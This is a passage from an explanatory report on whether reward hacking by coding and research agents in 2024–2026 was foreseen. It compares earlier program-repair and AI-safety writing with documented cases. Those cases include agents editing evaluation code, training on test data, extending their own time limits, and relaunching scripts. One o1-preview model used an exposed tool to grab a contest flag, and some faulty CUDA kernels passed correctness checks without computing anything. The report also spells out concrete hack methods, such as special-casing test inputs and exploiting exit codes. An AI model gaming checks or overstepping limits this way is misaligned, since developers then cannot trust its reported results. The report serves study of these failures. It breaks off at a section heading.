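# Whether reward hacking by coding and research agents in 2024–2026 was foreseen

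## Reward hacking and what had been written about it by mid-2024

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend, without doing the task. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which behavior that earns a higher score (the "reward") becomes more likely. "Specification gaming" means much the same thing. For decades the known examples came mostly from simulated creatures, video games and programs produced by simulated evolution. Between 2024 and 2026 reward hacking appeared repeatedly in agents, which are language models that act in steps with tools such as a command line, files and a code runner.

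This section judges the older literature against seven public cases from 2024–2026. The AI Scientist, a research agent, extended its own time limit (August 2024). The AI CUDA Engineer reported false speedups for kernels, small programs that run on a graphics processor (February 2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the answers its tests expected (February 2025), and a model OpenAI was training passed by preventing the tests from running (March 2025). OpenAI's o3 altered the scoring code on tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models (April–June 2025). Agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, found the fix in the project's history (2025–2026). In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, agents cooperated to cheat an evaluation (July 2026).

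By mid-2024, researchers had been writing about reward hacking for more than ten years. Some of what they wrote closely matches the later events, and some is so general that almost any failure would fit it.

### How an agent gets its score

The agent works on a task and produces some work, usually files of code. A program then inspects those files and gives them a numerical score. For software tasks, this program mostly runs unit tests, small programs that each check whether a piece of code gives the expected output for a given input. The wider term "scoring code" covers everything that turns the agent's work into a score, including any timer and any comparison with a reference answer.

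Take a task that asks for a function that sorts a list of numbers into ascending order, with three tests:

| Input | Expected output |
|---|---|
| [3, 1, 2] | [1, 2, 3] |
| [5, 4] | [4, 5] |
| [2, 2, 1] | [1, 2, 2] |

The score is the share of tests that the function passes. The designers want a function f for which f(x) = sorted(x) holds for every list x. The scoring code checks that equation at three values of x. So the following function gets full marks:

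```python
def sort_list(x):
    if x == [3, 1, 2]:
        return [1, 2, 3]
    if x == [5, 4]:
        return [4, 5]
    return [1, 2, 2]
```

It sorts nothing. This is special-casing: code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected outputs instead of solving the general problem.

Special-casing leaves the tests and the scoring code untouched, but an agent with access to the file system could also delete the tests or change their expected outputs. It could make the program exit with the code that signals success before the tests run. It could edit the scoring code to print 3/3, or find a finished solution elsewhere on the disk. Loose tests make cheating even easier. If they check only that the output is in ascending order, a function that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. If the designers also reward speed, the agent might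 do the sorting before the clock starts, or change the clock.

In November 2025, NIST, the US government's standards institute, explained that agents make this problem worse because running code gives them a flexible way to act on an environment, which opens many unintended routes to a solution. When judging whether an evaluation measures what it should, NIST counts anything that violates the evaluator's intent as cheating, whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. This definition also suits the older cases, since several involved programs that were incapable of knowing anything.

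### Four grades of foresight

A prior list, in what follows, is any dated document from before a case that names ways an AI system might game its score. A conference talk or a blog post qualifies. The documents differ a great deal in how much they commit to, and four grades keep the differences apart:

- Named as a category: the document contains only the general kind of hack, for example "exploits errors in the evaluation".
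- Named as a mechanism: it specifies which part the system would exploit and how, for example "edits the file that computes the reward".
- Named as a specific behavior: it describes essentially the act that later occurred, in the same kind of system. For the sorting task, this would be a warning that a language model will hard-code the three expected lists.
- Guarded against: the developers had a check, rule or test in place for the behavior before the run. For the sorting task, a fourth test that the agent never sees would do.

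Only documents dated before the run count as evidence that the behavior was foreseen, so a company's later remark that it had expected the behavior does not count. People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was after it has happened, as Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) warned in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The grade therefore depends on the documents' dates and exact wording.

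The first three grades concern what some researcher had written, not whether the people who built a particular system had it in mind. A warning in the proceedings of a software engineering conference shows that somebody could foresee the behavior, but it is not evidence that a team training a language model a decade later had read it. Evidence that the team had the behavior in mind would have to come from the team itself: a check in its scoring code, a rule in its instructions to the agent, or a document it wrote before the run.

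### Automatic program repair, 2009–2015

The early systems most similar to coding agents come from automatic program repair, a branch of software engineering that tries to fix bugs without a programmer. One of its best-known tools, GenProg, dates from 2009. It takes a buggy program and a set of tests, then generates random variants of the program by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program, concentrating on the lines that the failing tests execute. It runs the tests on every variant, favors those that pass more of them, recombines and mutates the survivors, and stops when a variant passes every test. The tests are GenProg's only information about what the program is supposed to do.

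Weimer (2013), one of GenProg's creators, described an early trial in a conference keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. The program to be repaired was nullhttpd, a small web server with a security hole in the way it handled POST requests, which browsers use to send data. The five tests of normal behavior covered things like fetching a page, but not POST. GenProg closed the hole by removing POST altogether, and all the tests passed. Adding a sixth test was enough to get a good repair.

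MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked that the output was in sorted order, and GenProg passed them by making the program always return an empty list.

In another set of experiments, the tests compared a program's output with a trusted output file. GenProg produced a program that deleted the trusted file and output nothing. Lehman and colleagues report that many perfect scores appeared at once after several generations, but the researchers inspected the programs by hand and found them as broken as before. One variant had deleted all the target files when it ran. The test function gave full marks when those files were missing, so every program in that generation scored perfectly, including those that had not tampered with anything.

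Weimer also described a case in which GenProg was repairing the interpreter for the programming language PHP. When a program ends on a Unix system, it returns a status number, part of which records the program's own exit code and part of which records whether the system had to kill it. GenProg's test harness and PHP's interpreted this number differently. GenProg then produced versions of PHP that always crashed, and the harness recorded each crash as a passed test.

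The researchers also capped the processor time a variant could use, to stop runaway programs, but GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which uses no processor time. Other variants killed the command shell that had started them, or took so much memory that the operating system shut down GenProg itself. Some emailed the developers so often that Amazon, which rented out the machines, sent a warning about spam. Weimer grouped these problems under "sandboxing", the practice of keeping such a system inside an isolated computing environment.

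He concluded that anyone writing a test for a repair tool should ask whether an empty program, an infinite loop, or a program that always crashes could pass it. His general formula was that the quality of a repair is the minimum of the quality of the technique and the quality of the test suite, so a better search cannot make up for weak tests. By 2013, a leading developer in the field was aware of the behavior and had published a short checklist against it.

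The checklist appeared after the field's best-known results had been published. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) downloaded the patches that three repair tools had reportedly found and reran the tests, this time checking the actual output. They called a patch plausible if it gave the right output for every input in the tests, and correct if it removed the defect. For comparison, they wrote a fourth tool, Kali, which can only remove functionality.

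| Tool | Defects considered | Reported as fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

The drop from 55 to 18 came from faulty scoring code. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited with code 0, which signals success, and ignored the image it produced. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and the harness ran it on the newly patched interpreter, so a patch could change the behavior of the program used to test it. A crash could pass, as Weimer had said, and so could a script that exited early with code 0 after a test had failed.

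The further drop from 18 to 2 has a different cause. GenProg's 110 plausible patches did produce the right output on every test, but 104 of them amounted to a single deletion or an added early exit. Typically, one test exercised a faulty feature and no other test needed it, so the simplest way to pass was to remove the feature. One patch removed a faulty overflow check from libtiff, which reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run code.

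Qi and colleagues then repaired the harness, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the defects, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. Better tests therefore stopped the hacks without leading GenProg to correct repairs, partly because its available edits rarely included a correct fix and 36 of the 105 supposed bugs were deliberate changes in functionality. Neither point explains the 37 defects for which no reported patch gave the right output even on the tests used to accept it.

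Known hacks were also slow to be fixed in practice. When Qi and colleagues submitted their paper, the benchmark's maintainers had corrected the crash error, but the patched PHP interpreter still ran its own tests and the libtiff scripts still checked only the exit code.

Smith, Barr and colleagues measured the same weakness in a more controlled way in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015. They collected 998 buggy student versions of six small programs from an introductory course. Each program had two independent sets of tests, one written by the instructor and one produced largely by an automatic tool. The researchers gave the repair tools the instructor's tests and held back the other set to judge the patches. GenProg found a patch that passed all the instructor's tests for 466 of the 778 versions that had failed at least one of them. The median patch passed 75 percent of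 the held-out tests. For programs that already passed most of their tests, a repair was at least as likely to break something as to fix something.

The students could submit as often as they liked, and each time they learned how many tests had passed but not which. Their fixes also overfitted to the instructor's tests, and the tools did no worse than the students. Some of what looks like gaming therefore happens whenever a person or program works toward a short list of checks, though it is harder to explain deleting the reference file that way.

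### The general warnings of 2016 and 2017

AI safety researchers approached the problem more abstractly. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues included reward hacking among five research problems they thought were ready for experiments. They defined it as a clever, easy solution that formally maximizes the objective but perverts the designer's intent. They worked at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and Dario Amodei later became chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude.

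"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses an imaginary cleaning robot as its main example, and in one case the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess and so shuts its eyes. The section on reward hacking opens with a software example, in which an agent discovers a buffer overflow, a bug that lets data spill outside the memory set aside for it, in its own reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. The paper points out that, from the agent's perspective, the overflow is part of how the environment works rather than a bug, so exploiting it is as valid as any other strategy.

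"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists six sources of reward hacking, three of which bear directly on coding agents. One is complexity. Bugs multiply as programs grow, and the chance that a workable hack exists likewise rises with the complexity of the agent and the strategies open to it. Another is Goodhart's law, the rule from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target. The third and most specific is "environmental embedding". Even an abstract score has to be computed somewhere, in a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with that place and give itself any score it likes. For example, an agent playing a board game could tamper with the sensor that counts the score. The paper describes this form of reward hacking as especially difficult to prevent.

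"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) predicted that reward hacking would probably become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, though in the simple systems of the time it might not occur or might be easy to correct. It proposed many possible defenses, including a sandbox between the agent and its reward signal, formal verification of the parts that matter, several different rewards at once, and "trip wires", which are weaknesses that developers plant on purpose and monitor so that they learn at once if an agent exploits one. It added that a capable enough agent might notice a trip wire, avoid it and do something less obvious instead. It also acknowledged that work on reward hacking had so far been mostly theoretical.

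Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, described an agent playing the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are meant to finish the race, but they score points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games, assuming that the score would reflect whether the player finished. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

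The CoastRunners boat is probably the most familiar example of reward hacking, but it is a weak forecast of how coding agents would behave. The agent exploited a badly chosen score but never touched the program that kept it, and nothing in the example resembles a test suite. OpenAI's post about the boat does draw a broader lesson, that developers often settle for imperfect measures that are easy to take, and it refers readers to *Concrete Problems*.

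In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned several of these worries into experiments. They built a suite of very small environments at DeepMind, including one for reward gaming and one in which the agent's supervisor is sometimes absent. Each environment has a reward and a separate measure of performance that the agent cannot see. Smith and colleagues had used held-out tests in much the same way, in a field with different terminology.

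### The collections of 2018 and after

By 2018 many such incidents had happened, but few people could have listed them because, according to Lehman and colleagues, researchers who evolve programs or simulated creatures tended to treat a hack as an obstacle. They fixed the bug, reran the experiment and told the story at a conference. To get the stories into print, the organizers wrote to the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes from more than 50 researchers. Lehman and colleagues thought the most common surprise in their field was probably the gap between what an experimenter means to select for and what the experiment does select for.

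The collection includes the GenProg episodes and two others that are relevant to later agents. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied forces so large that the value overflowed to zero in the simulator, which then calculated no strain on the plane or the pilot. This resembles the reward function overflow that Amodei and colleagues imagined in 2016.

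In the other episode, Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation he measured the mutant in a separate test environment and removed it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to recognize them and stop replicating, much as special-cased code responds to known test inputs. Ofria tried the obvious remedy of varying the inputs, but the organisms then evolved to perform the rate-boosting tasks only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. In the end he had to track replication rates along each line of descent.

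Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, began a public spreadsheet of such cases in the same year, with a form through which anyone could submit more. It became the standard reference. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, put its length at around 60 examples. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy saved before mid-2024, has about the same number, and the newest work in it dates from 2021. Most of its rows concern simulated bodies, robots and games. A handful are closer to the later cases:

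- "Program repair - sorting" and "Program repair - files" are GenProg's empty list and its deleted reference file, each with the test and the hack spelled out in a line.
- "Eurisko - authorship", from a 1984 account, concerns a program that gained points by inserting its own name as the author of valuable items.
- "Playing dumb" is the story of Ofria's organisms.
- "Timing attack" concerns an image classifier that worked out the right labels from where the images sat on the hard drive. Its source is a comment on a web forum.

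Only one entry in the spreadsheet involves a language model. In a 2019 OpenAI experiment, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write obscene text. This was the developers' mistake rather than an exploit by the model. The spreadsheet does not include Weimer's crashing and sleeping programs, so a developer who relied on it alone would have learned of two of his episodes but not those involving exit codes and time limits.

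Krakovna and colleagues also discussed tampering. They noted that designers usually assume an agent cannot affect the specification of its own task, which is true in a sandboxed simulator but not in the real world, where the reward function is stored on a computer. In their extreme example, "a very advanced AI system" hijacks the computer it runs on and sets its own reward. They described the mechanism clearly, but a reader would infer that such tampering was some way off. They also expected correct specification to matter more as training methods improved, because stronger methods find intricate loopholes that weaker ones miss.

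### Grades for tests, scoring code and timing

| Document | Unit tests | Scoring code | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimer, 2013 | mechanism | mechanism | mechanism |
| Qi and colleagues, 2015 | mechanism | mechanism | not named |
| Smith and colleagues, 2015 | category | not named | not named |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | category | mechanism | category |
| OpenAI, 2016 | category | category | category |
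| Lehman and colleagues, 2018 | mechanism | mechanism | mechanism |
| *Specification Gaming Examples*, from 2018 | mechanism | mechanism | category |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | category | mechanism | category |

Some of these grades are debatable. The GenProg entries are graded no higher than "mechanism" because the third grade requires the same kind of system, and GenProg made blind edits, whereas a language model reads the task and plans. Someone who cares mainly about whether code was written to pass tests could reasonably put the deleted reference file one grade higher.

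Of the table's columns, timing has the least coverage. Weimer and Lehman et al. get credit for a mechanism because a program that sleeps to stay under a limit on processor time exploits the way a scorer measures time. None of the entries describes making slow code look fast, which is a different trick. The "timing attack" doesn't match either, because that program used timing to discover answers and did not interfere with the measurement of its own speed.

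### A language model and an array of the wrong shape

An example with a language model appeared in October 2023 in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, which describes a program that asks a language model for better versions of a piece of code, scores them with a utility function and keeps the best. The researchers then had this "improver" work on its own code. The paper's short section on reward hacking advises care in defining the utility function and cites *Concrete Problems*. The researchers also admit that they "had not considered" that the generated code might return its predictions as an array with different dimensions from those intended.

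When an array of predictions has a different shape from the array of answers, numerical software will often stretch one to fit the other, and the comparison can then count unintended matches. Code written by a language model exploited this flaw in the scoring code, so for that one act the paper reaches the third grade, a specific behavior in the same kind of system.

The developers admitted that they had not foreseen this hack, which a single line of code rejecting arrays of the wrong shape would have stopped. Their write-up cites *Concrete Problems*, but it was written afterward, so the citation doesn't show that they had that paper in mind when they ran the experiment.

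## The AI Scientist: a research agent that extended its own time limit (August 2024)

In August 2024 Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, announced The AI Scientist, which uses language models to carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to a finished paper. Sakana built it with researchers at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. The AI Scientist could edit an experiment, read the error messages when it failed and try again, whereas the improver in the STOP experiment could only propose better versions of a piece of code. Some of The AI Scientist's edits changed limits that its developers had set.

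### From idea to paper

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu et al., 2024) describes a process that starts from a template containing a short working program that trains a small model, a script for drawing graphs, and the outline of a paper. A language model proposes research ideas, rates them for interest, novelty and feasibility, and searches an online index of papers to drop ideas too close to existing work.

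Aider, a coding assistant that uses the same language model, then plans a series of experiments and edits the template's code, which the system runs. If the run crashes or takes too long, the system returns the error to Aider, which can fix the code and try again up to four times. After a successful run, Aider takes notes and plans the next experiment, for up to five rounds. Aider then writes the paper section by section, and a separate reviewer based on OpenAI's GPT-4o grades the paper using the guidelines of a major conference.

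Each paper cost less than $15 to produce. Lu and colleagues tried four language models on three research topics, with just over 600 ideas in all. A later version of the system wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) described the work in *Nature*.

The AI Scientist's developers gave it an error message and asked it to fix the code. They did not train the language model during this process, so the system did not learn its shortcuts from rewards it received along the way.

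### What it did when runs failed

When experiments ran past the time limit, the agent sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. In one published example, it changed the limit from two hours to four.

In another run, the agent added a command that made the experiment script start new copies of itself, which multiplied until a person stepped in. A third run saved a copy of the model at every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage. The agent also sometimes imported software libraries that the developers did not recognize.

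The agent's notes, in screenshots that Sakana published, read like ordinary troubleshooting. In one, the agent wrote that a run had timed out after 7,200 seconds and proposed either raising the limit or adding a way to handle time-outs. In another, it explained that the relaunch would start the next experiment automatically once the current one ended. According to the released prompt, "we will run" a certain command after each change, and a model could easily misread this as a request to put the command into the code.

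The agent probably didn't break a rule. The released code contains no instruction to leave the time limit alone, and it keeps the timer in a separate program that the agent has no reason to edit. The published screenshot, which seems to come from an earlier version of the system, shows a change to the experiment file, which the agent was supposed to edit. Nobody outside the team can confirm what instructions the agent had about the limit in that version. Sakana AI described the agent as "modifying and launching its own execution script", which may make the episode sound more like an escape from its restrictions than it was.

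How often this happened is also unknown. Lu and colleagues write only that it happened "in some cases", and they do not report whether any of the extended runs finished or whether their results went into a paper.

The developers also describe a case where the same habit helped. They had forgotten to create the results folder in one template, and in every run that produced a paper, the agent had first noticed the error and fixed it. The agent encountered both the missing folder and the expired time limit as errors to fix. The developers wanted it to create the folder but leave the time limit in place, and as far as the released prompts show, they had not told it to treat the two differently.

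Extending a time limit fits the definition of reward hacking only loosely. A four-hour experiment is still a real experiment, and there is no evidence that running one got the agent a better score. The paper gives a clearer example in a single sentence. Success on the language-modeling topic was measured by perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next piece of text. Lu and colleagues report that a few of the agent's ideas "effectively cheat" by leaking information from later text into the prediction, which can lower perplexity without making the model better at predicting. The "bloopers" section of Sakana's announcement included the relaunch and the time limit but not the leak.

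### Whether the developers expected it

In 2024 Lu and colleagues wrote that the system had "minimal direct sandboxing", and that this had led to "several unexpected and sometimes undesirable outcomes".

The team gave another account two years later in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behavior written as a sequel to the 2018 collection by Lehman and colleagues. The team recalled having "very few presuppositions about what an autonomous science agent could achieve". They also wrote that the agent ran its code in a "controlled sandbox", which is hard to reconcile with the 2024 wording. The 2024 description deserves more weight, since the team wrote it soon after the runs and had no obvious reason to understate its precautions.

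The 2024 paper recommends strictly sandboxing the system in a container (a closed-off software environment), with limits on storage and no internet access except to the index of papers. These measures would have contained the terabyte of saved models and probably the runaway processes. They would not have protected the time limit, because an agent inside a sealed container can still change a number in a file it has permission to edit. Keeping the timer where the agent cannot change it, as the released code does, prevents this.

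### Which earlier list contained it

Lu and colleagues cite one earlier collection of cases, by Lehman and colleagues, for the general idea that a program may bypass an experimenter's constraints. The closest case in it is GenProg's sleeping programs, which exploited how the system measured processor time without changing the cap, whereas The AI Scientist extended its time limit.

None of the earlier lists covered so far describes a program that raises its own time limit, so the foresight here is graded "named as a category". A generous reader could call it a mechanism, because the target was the same and only the method differed. The relaunching script is also graded "named as a category". GenProg's variants had exhausted memory and shut down the system running them, but none had started a chain of copies.

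Jeff Clune helped write both the 2018 collection and the paper on The AI Scientist, so at least one member of the team had already gathered stories of programs that evaded their experimenters' controls. The team still built a version in which the agent could edit its time limit. There is no record of whether anyone thought of the old stories while designing the system.

Other developers may have known more than they published. Dharna and colleagues also interviewed Alex Novikov about FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023 in which a language model writes programs and an automatic scorer runs them. Novikov thought this setup "particularly prone to reward hacking" and described programs that altered their own inputs, returned complex numbers where the scorer expected ordinary ones, or produced odd outputs that triggered special cases in the scoring. One program found the correct answer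 in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

That last example closely resembles GenProg deleting its trusted output file, except that a language model wrote the code. Novikov, whose account appeared in August 2026, gave no dates and said only that the team saw these things "over time". If some of the hacks date from 2023, Google DeepMind had seen specific behaviors that other developers would have wanted to know about. They can't count as a prior list, because nobody outside the company could have read about them.

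### OpenAI's o1 and the broken challenge

A month after Sakana's announcement, OpenAI (2024) reported a related episode in the system card for its o1 models, the safety document released with them. OpenAI was testing the models on hacking contests, in which the player must break into a deliberately weak system and recover a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In one attempt, the target system failed to start because of a bug in OpenAI's test environment. This made the task impossible to solve as instructed, so any passing score would show a reward hack.

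The model, a version of o1-preview without its final safety training, looked for the cause of the fault and found a management tool that a configuration mistake had left open. It first tried to repair the broken target. When that failed, it used the tool to obtain the flag directly.

OpenAI called the behavior "benign" and placed it among the troubleshooting tasks "we expect models to perform". In the same sentence, it wrote that when the model's goal proved impossible, the model gathered more resources and used them to reach the goal "in an unexpected way". OpenAI connected this with power seeking, the old worry in AI safety that a system with almost any goal will find it useful to acquire resources and access. These remarks suggest that OpenAI expected competent troubleshooting but did not expect it to give the model the answer to the test.

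On the contest problems that worked properly, most of the solutions the o1 models found were shortcuts "the contest organizers did not foresee", according to a footnote in the same document. For example, one challenge was meant to require an advanced programming technique, but the models solved it with a simple one. OpenAI also observed that better reasoning had contributed to more reward hacking than in GPT-4o, though it gave no rate. This fits Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 prediction about stronger methods.

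The prior lists again include a category for this episode. The nearest entry is the "timing attack" in Krakovna's spreadsheet, where the answer also came from the surrounding computer and not from the problem. The model did not escape, because OpenAI had built its infrastructure not to rely on the faulty boundary for security. That precaution did not stop the model from passing a test it had not solved.

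### Rules written in advance: MLE-bench

By October 2024 some benchmark builders were planning for cheating from the start. *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an OpenAI project, gave agents 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. The agent had up to 24 hours to train a model and submit its predictions. The benchmark then compared its score with those of the original human competitors and awarded a bronze, silver or gold medal under Kaggle's medal rules.

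Winning solutions to past competitions are often public, so the instructions prohibited agents from looking at other people's solutions and made plagiarism grounds for disqualification. They also prohibited agents from writing predictions by hand, since a language model may have memorized the answers. Agents could check whether a submission had the right format, but the checking tool did not reveal the score, so they could not use it to find the answers by repeated guessing.

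Two programs checked whether agents followed the rules. One used a language model to check from the agent's logs and code whether the agent had written the submission by hand, called another language model for help, or tried to reach resources without authorization. The other compared the agent's code with the top 50 public solutions for that competition and flagged anything more than 60 percent similar.

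Chan and colleagues ran the log checker on every medal-winning submission. For the best agent, which used o1-preview, it flagged 14.1 percent as written by hand. For an agent using Meta's Llama 3.1, it flagged 11.8 percent for trying to reach unauthorized resources. Human reviewers judged all the flags to be false alarms. The plagiarism detector found nothing above its threshold.

These behaviors are graded "guarded against", and they are the first in this history that researchers guarded against before the reported runs. The clean result may mean that the agents of 2024 cheated very little on these tasks, but it may also reflect gaps in the checks. The researchers checked only submissions that won medals, and they did not measure how many violations the log checker would miss. They also acknowledged that neither tool could easily detect an agent reusing the general strategy of a winning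 solution.

### Rules written after the fact: PostTrainBench

Agents found more ways to cheat in a harder test that appeared in March 2026. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Each agent received a small raw model, a benchmark to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on one graphics processor. Pairing each of four models with each of seven benchmarks gave 28 tasks, and the leading agents did each task three times.

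Four of the seven rules in the instructions concern cheating. They forbid training on the benchmark's test data, modifying the evaluation script, working outside the assigned folder, and using any model other than the one supplied. An AI judge then read each run's code. If it found cheating, the run received the untrained model's score.

At least some of these rules came from experience. In early trials with simpler instructions, a Codex agent (OpenAI's) edited the evaluation code to inflate its scores. A Claude agent did no training and instead downloaded an assistant that the small model's developer had already trained. Rank and colleagues responded by changing the instructions and adding the judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a paper on whether agents take optional shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, describes all four rules as apparent patches added after preliminary experiments. The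 PostTrainBench paper confirms this for the rules against editing the evaluation code and substituting another model, but it does not show when the ban on test data was written. That ban would have been an obvious precaution even without the early trials, because training on test data is a well-known mistake in machine learning.

| Violation | Reported cases | Forbidden in the final instructions | Covered by the judge's instructions |
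|---|---|---|---|
| Training on test data | 23 flags across five agents, plus repeated cases with GPT-5.1 Codex Max | yes | yes |
| Submitting someone else's finished model | one, and one agent in early trials | yes | yes |
| Editing the evaluation code | one agent, in early trials | yes | no |
| Using OpenAI's paid service to create training data | one | yes | no |
| Changing the model's settings to get a different prompt format | one | no | no |

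The researchers had therefore both forbidden and screened for most of the violations. The rules did not prevent them, though the judge caught many. Claude Opus 4.6 received 12 of the 23 flags in its 84 runs, and eight of the 12 involved HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro received none. Rank and colleagues do not report enough about the other agents' runs to calculate an overall rate.

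MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of a science benchmark and repeated them ten times, with a code comment saying the purpose was to overfit. Opus 4.6 copied test problems into its training data and in one case added a suffix to the function names, which made the copying harder to spot. Opus 4.6 also used a public dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, which could easily have been an accident. The judge had instructions to treat unclear cases as violations, so the 23 flags probably include both deliberate copying and carelessness.

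GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four small models on the test questions of a tool-use benchmark. The public copy of that benchmark stores its test questions under the label "train", and the agent often failed to notice this. Under NIST's definition, this would still be cheating, whether or not the agent knew.

The same agent made the only forbidden use of OpenAI's service. About two and a half hours into the run, it noted that it was not allowed to use the service to create training data. With about three hours left, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway. Rank and colleagues think the restriction had probably dropped out of the model's context window by then. If so, a rule stated only at the start offers little protection in a ten-hour run.

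PostTrainBench also suggests that more capable agents break rules more often, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags. The evidence is thin. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second, only 1.6 percentage points behind, and had no flags. The flag count also depends on an AI judge, which the paper acknowledges can err in either direction, and the paper does not report a human review of every flag. In MLE-bench, human reviewers overturned all the flags. The comments that PostTrainBench's agents left in their code make a similar outcome very unlikely here, but the exact number of violations remains uncertain.

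No rule prohibited one of the hacks in the table. Gemini 3 Pro had trained a small model with one prompt format and then discovered that the evaluation script would use another. The rules forbade changing the script or its templates. The agent instead changed the small model's settings so that the script would identify it as a different kind of model and use the format from training. The agent reported the change in its final message.

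## The AI CUDA Engineer: false speedups from an exploited evaluation (February 2025)

Sakana AI announced a second research agent, the AI CUDA Engineer, on February 20, 2025, six months after The AI Scientist. The agent writes kernels for CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its graphics processors. Engineers who can write fast CUDA kernels are scarce. Sakana claimed that the agent's kernels ran common machine-learning operations 10 to 100 times faster than the standard software. Two days later the company apologized, because some of the fastest kernels had passed the correctness check without doing the calculation.

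Unlike The AI Scientist's longer time limit, which had no known effect on its scores, this hack inflated the results that Sakana was advertising.

### How the agent searched for fast kernels

Most machine-learning code relies on PyTorch, a software library whose operations already use kernels that experts tuned by hand. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad et al., 2025) describes an agent that tries to write faster kernels in four stages. First, a language model rewrites a PyTorch operation as a plain function that takes all its parameters as inputs. A model then translates the function into a CUDA kernel. The agent runs the kernel and compares its output with PyTorch's. If there is an error, the agent sends the model a summary of it, and the model tries again.

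The third stage is an evolutionary search for speed. For each operation, a mix of models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, proposes 40 kernels, four at a time. The agent discards those that fail the correctness check and times the others on an Nvidia H100 data-center processor. It then gives the models up to five of the timed kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest to show which changes helped. In the fourth stage, the agent stores good kernels in an archive and retrieves them as examples for similar operations.

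Nobody trained the models during this process, so the pressure to score well came from selection. If the check wrongly accepted a kernel that did no work, its measured runtime would be very short, and the agent would show it to the models as the best example so far. The kernel could then spread to other operations through the archive. This can happen without any intent to cheat, as it did with GenProg's blind edits. The models may have written the faulty kernels by mistake, and nothing in Sakana's paper suggests that they did it on purpose.

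### The benchmark and the claims

The operations came from KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks assembled at Stanford. It contains 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, test a kernel by giving it and PyTorch the same five sets of random numbers and comparing the outputs, which may differ slightly because of rounding. They then time 100 runs of each and divide the averages:

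speedup = (PyTorch's time) / (new kernel's time)

The benchmark's main score, called fast_p, is the share of tasks with a kernel that is correct and has a speedup greater than p.

Speedup has no upper limit, so a kernel that wrongly passes the correctness check can score far higher than any correct kernel. If PyTorch takes 3 milliseconds for an operation, a correct kernel that takes 2 milliseconds has a speedup of 1.5. A kernel that does nothing might return in 0.02 milliseconds, for a speedup of 150.

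Lange and colleagues report that their agent matched or beat PyTorch on 186 of the 250 tasks. The median speedup over all the tasks was only 1.34x. The claim of 10x to 100x was based on a few extreme cases, including about 57x for multiplying by a diagonal matrix and up to 128x for a sequence of operations that starts with a three-dimensional convolution.

Sakana also released an archive of 30,615 kernels, of which it counted 17,481 as correct. This total may be wrong even if none of the kernels were hacks. In the table's row for complete networks, the errors add up to 3,271, the same number listed as correct, so someone probably switched two columns. Switching them back would reduce the total to 16,459.

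Publishing the kernels allowed outsiders to test them, and users of the social network X found problems within about a day. One kernel had a claimed speedup of 150x. A user found that it ran about three times slower than PyTorch, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* (2025), a TechCrunch report that the Kowatek blog reposted. The report also quotes Lucas Beyer, then at OpenAI, who described Sakana's code as "wrong in [a] subtle way". Another user, known as main_horse, helped Sakana identify the fault, which the company called a "memory exploit".

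### How a kernel that computes nothing can pass

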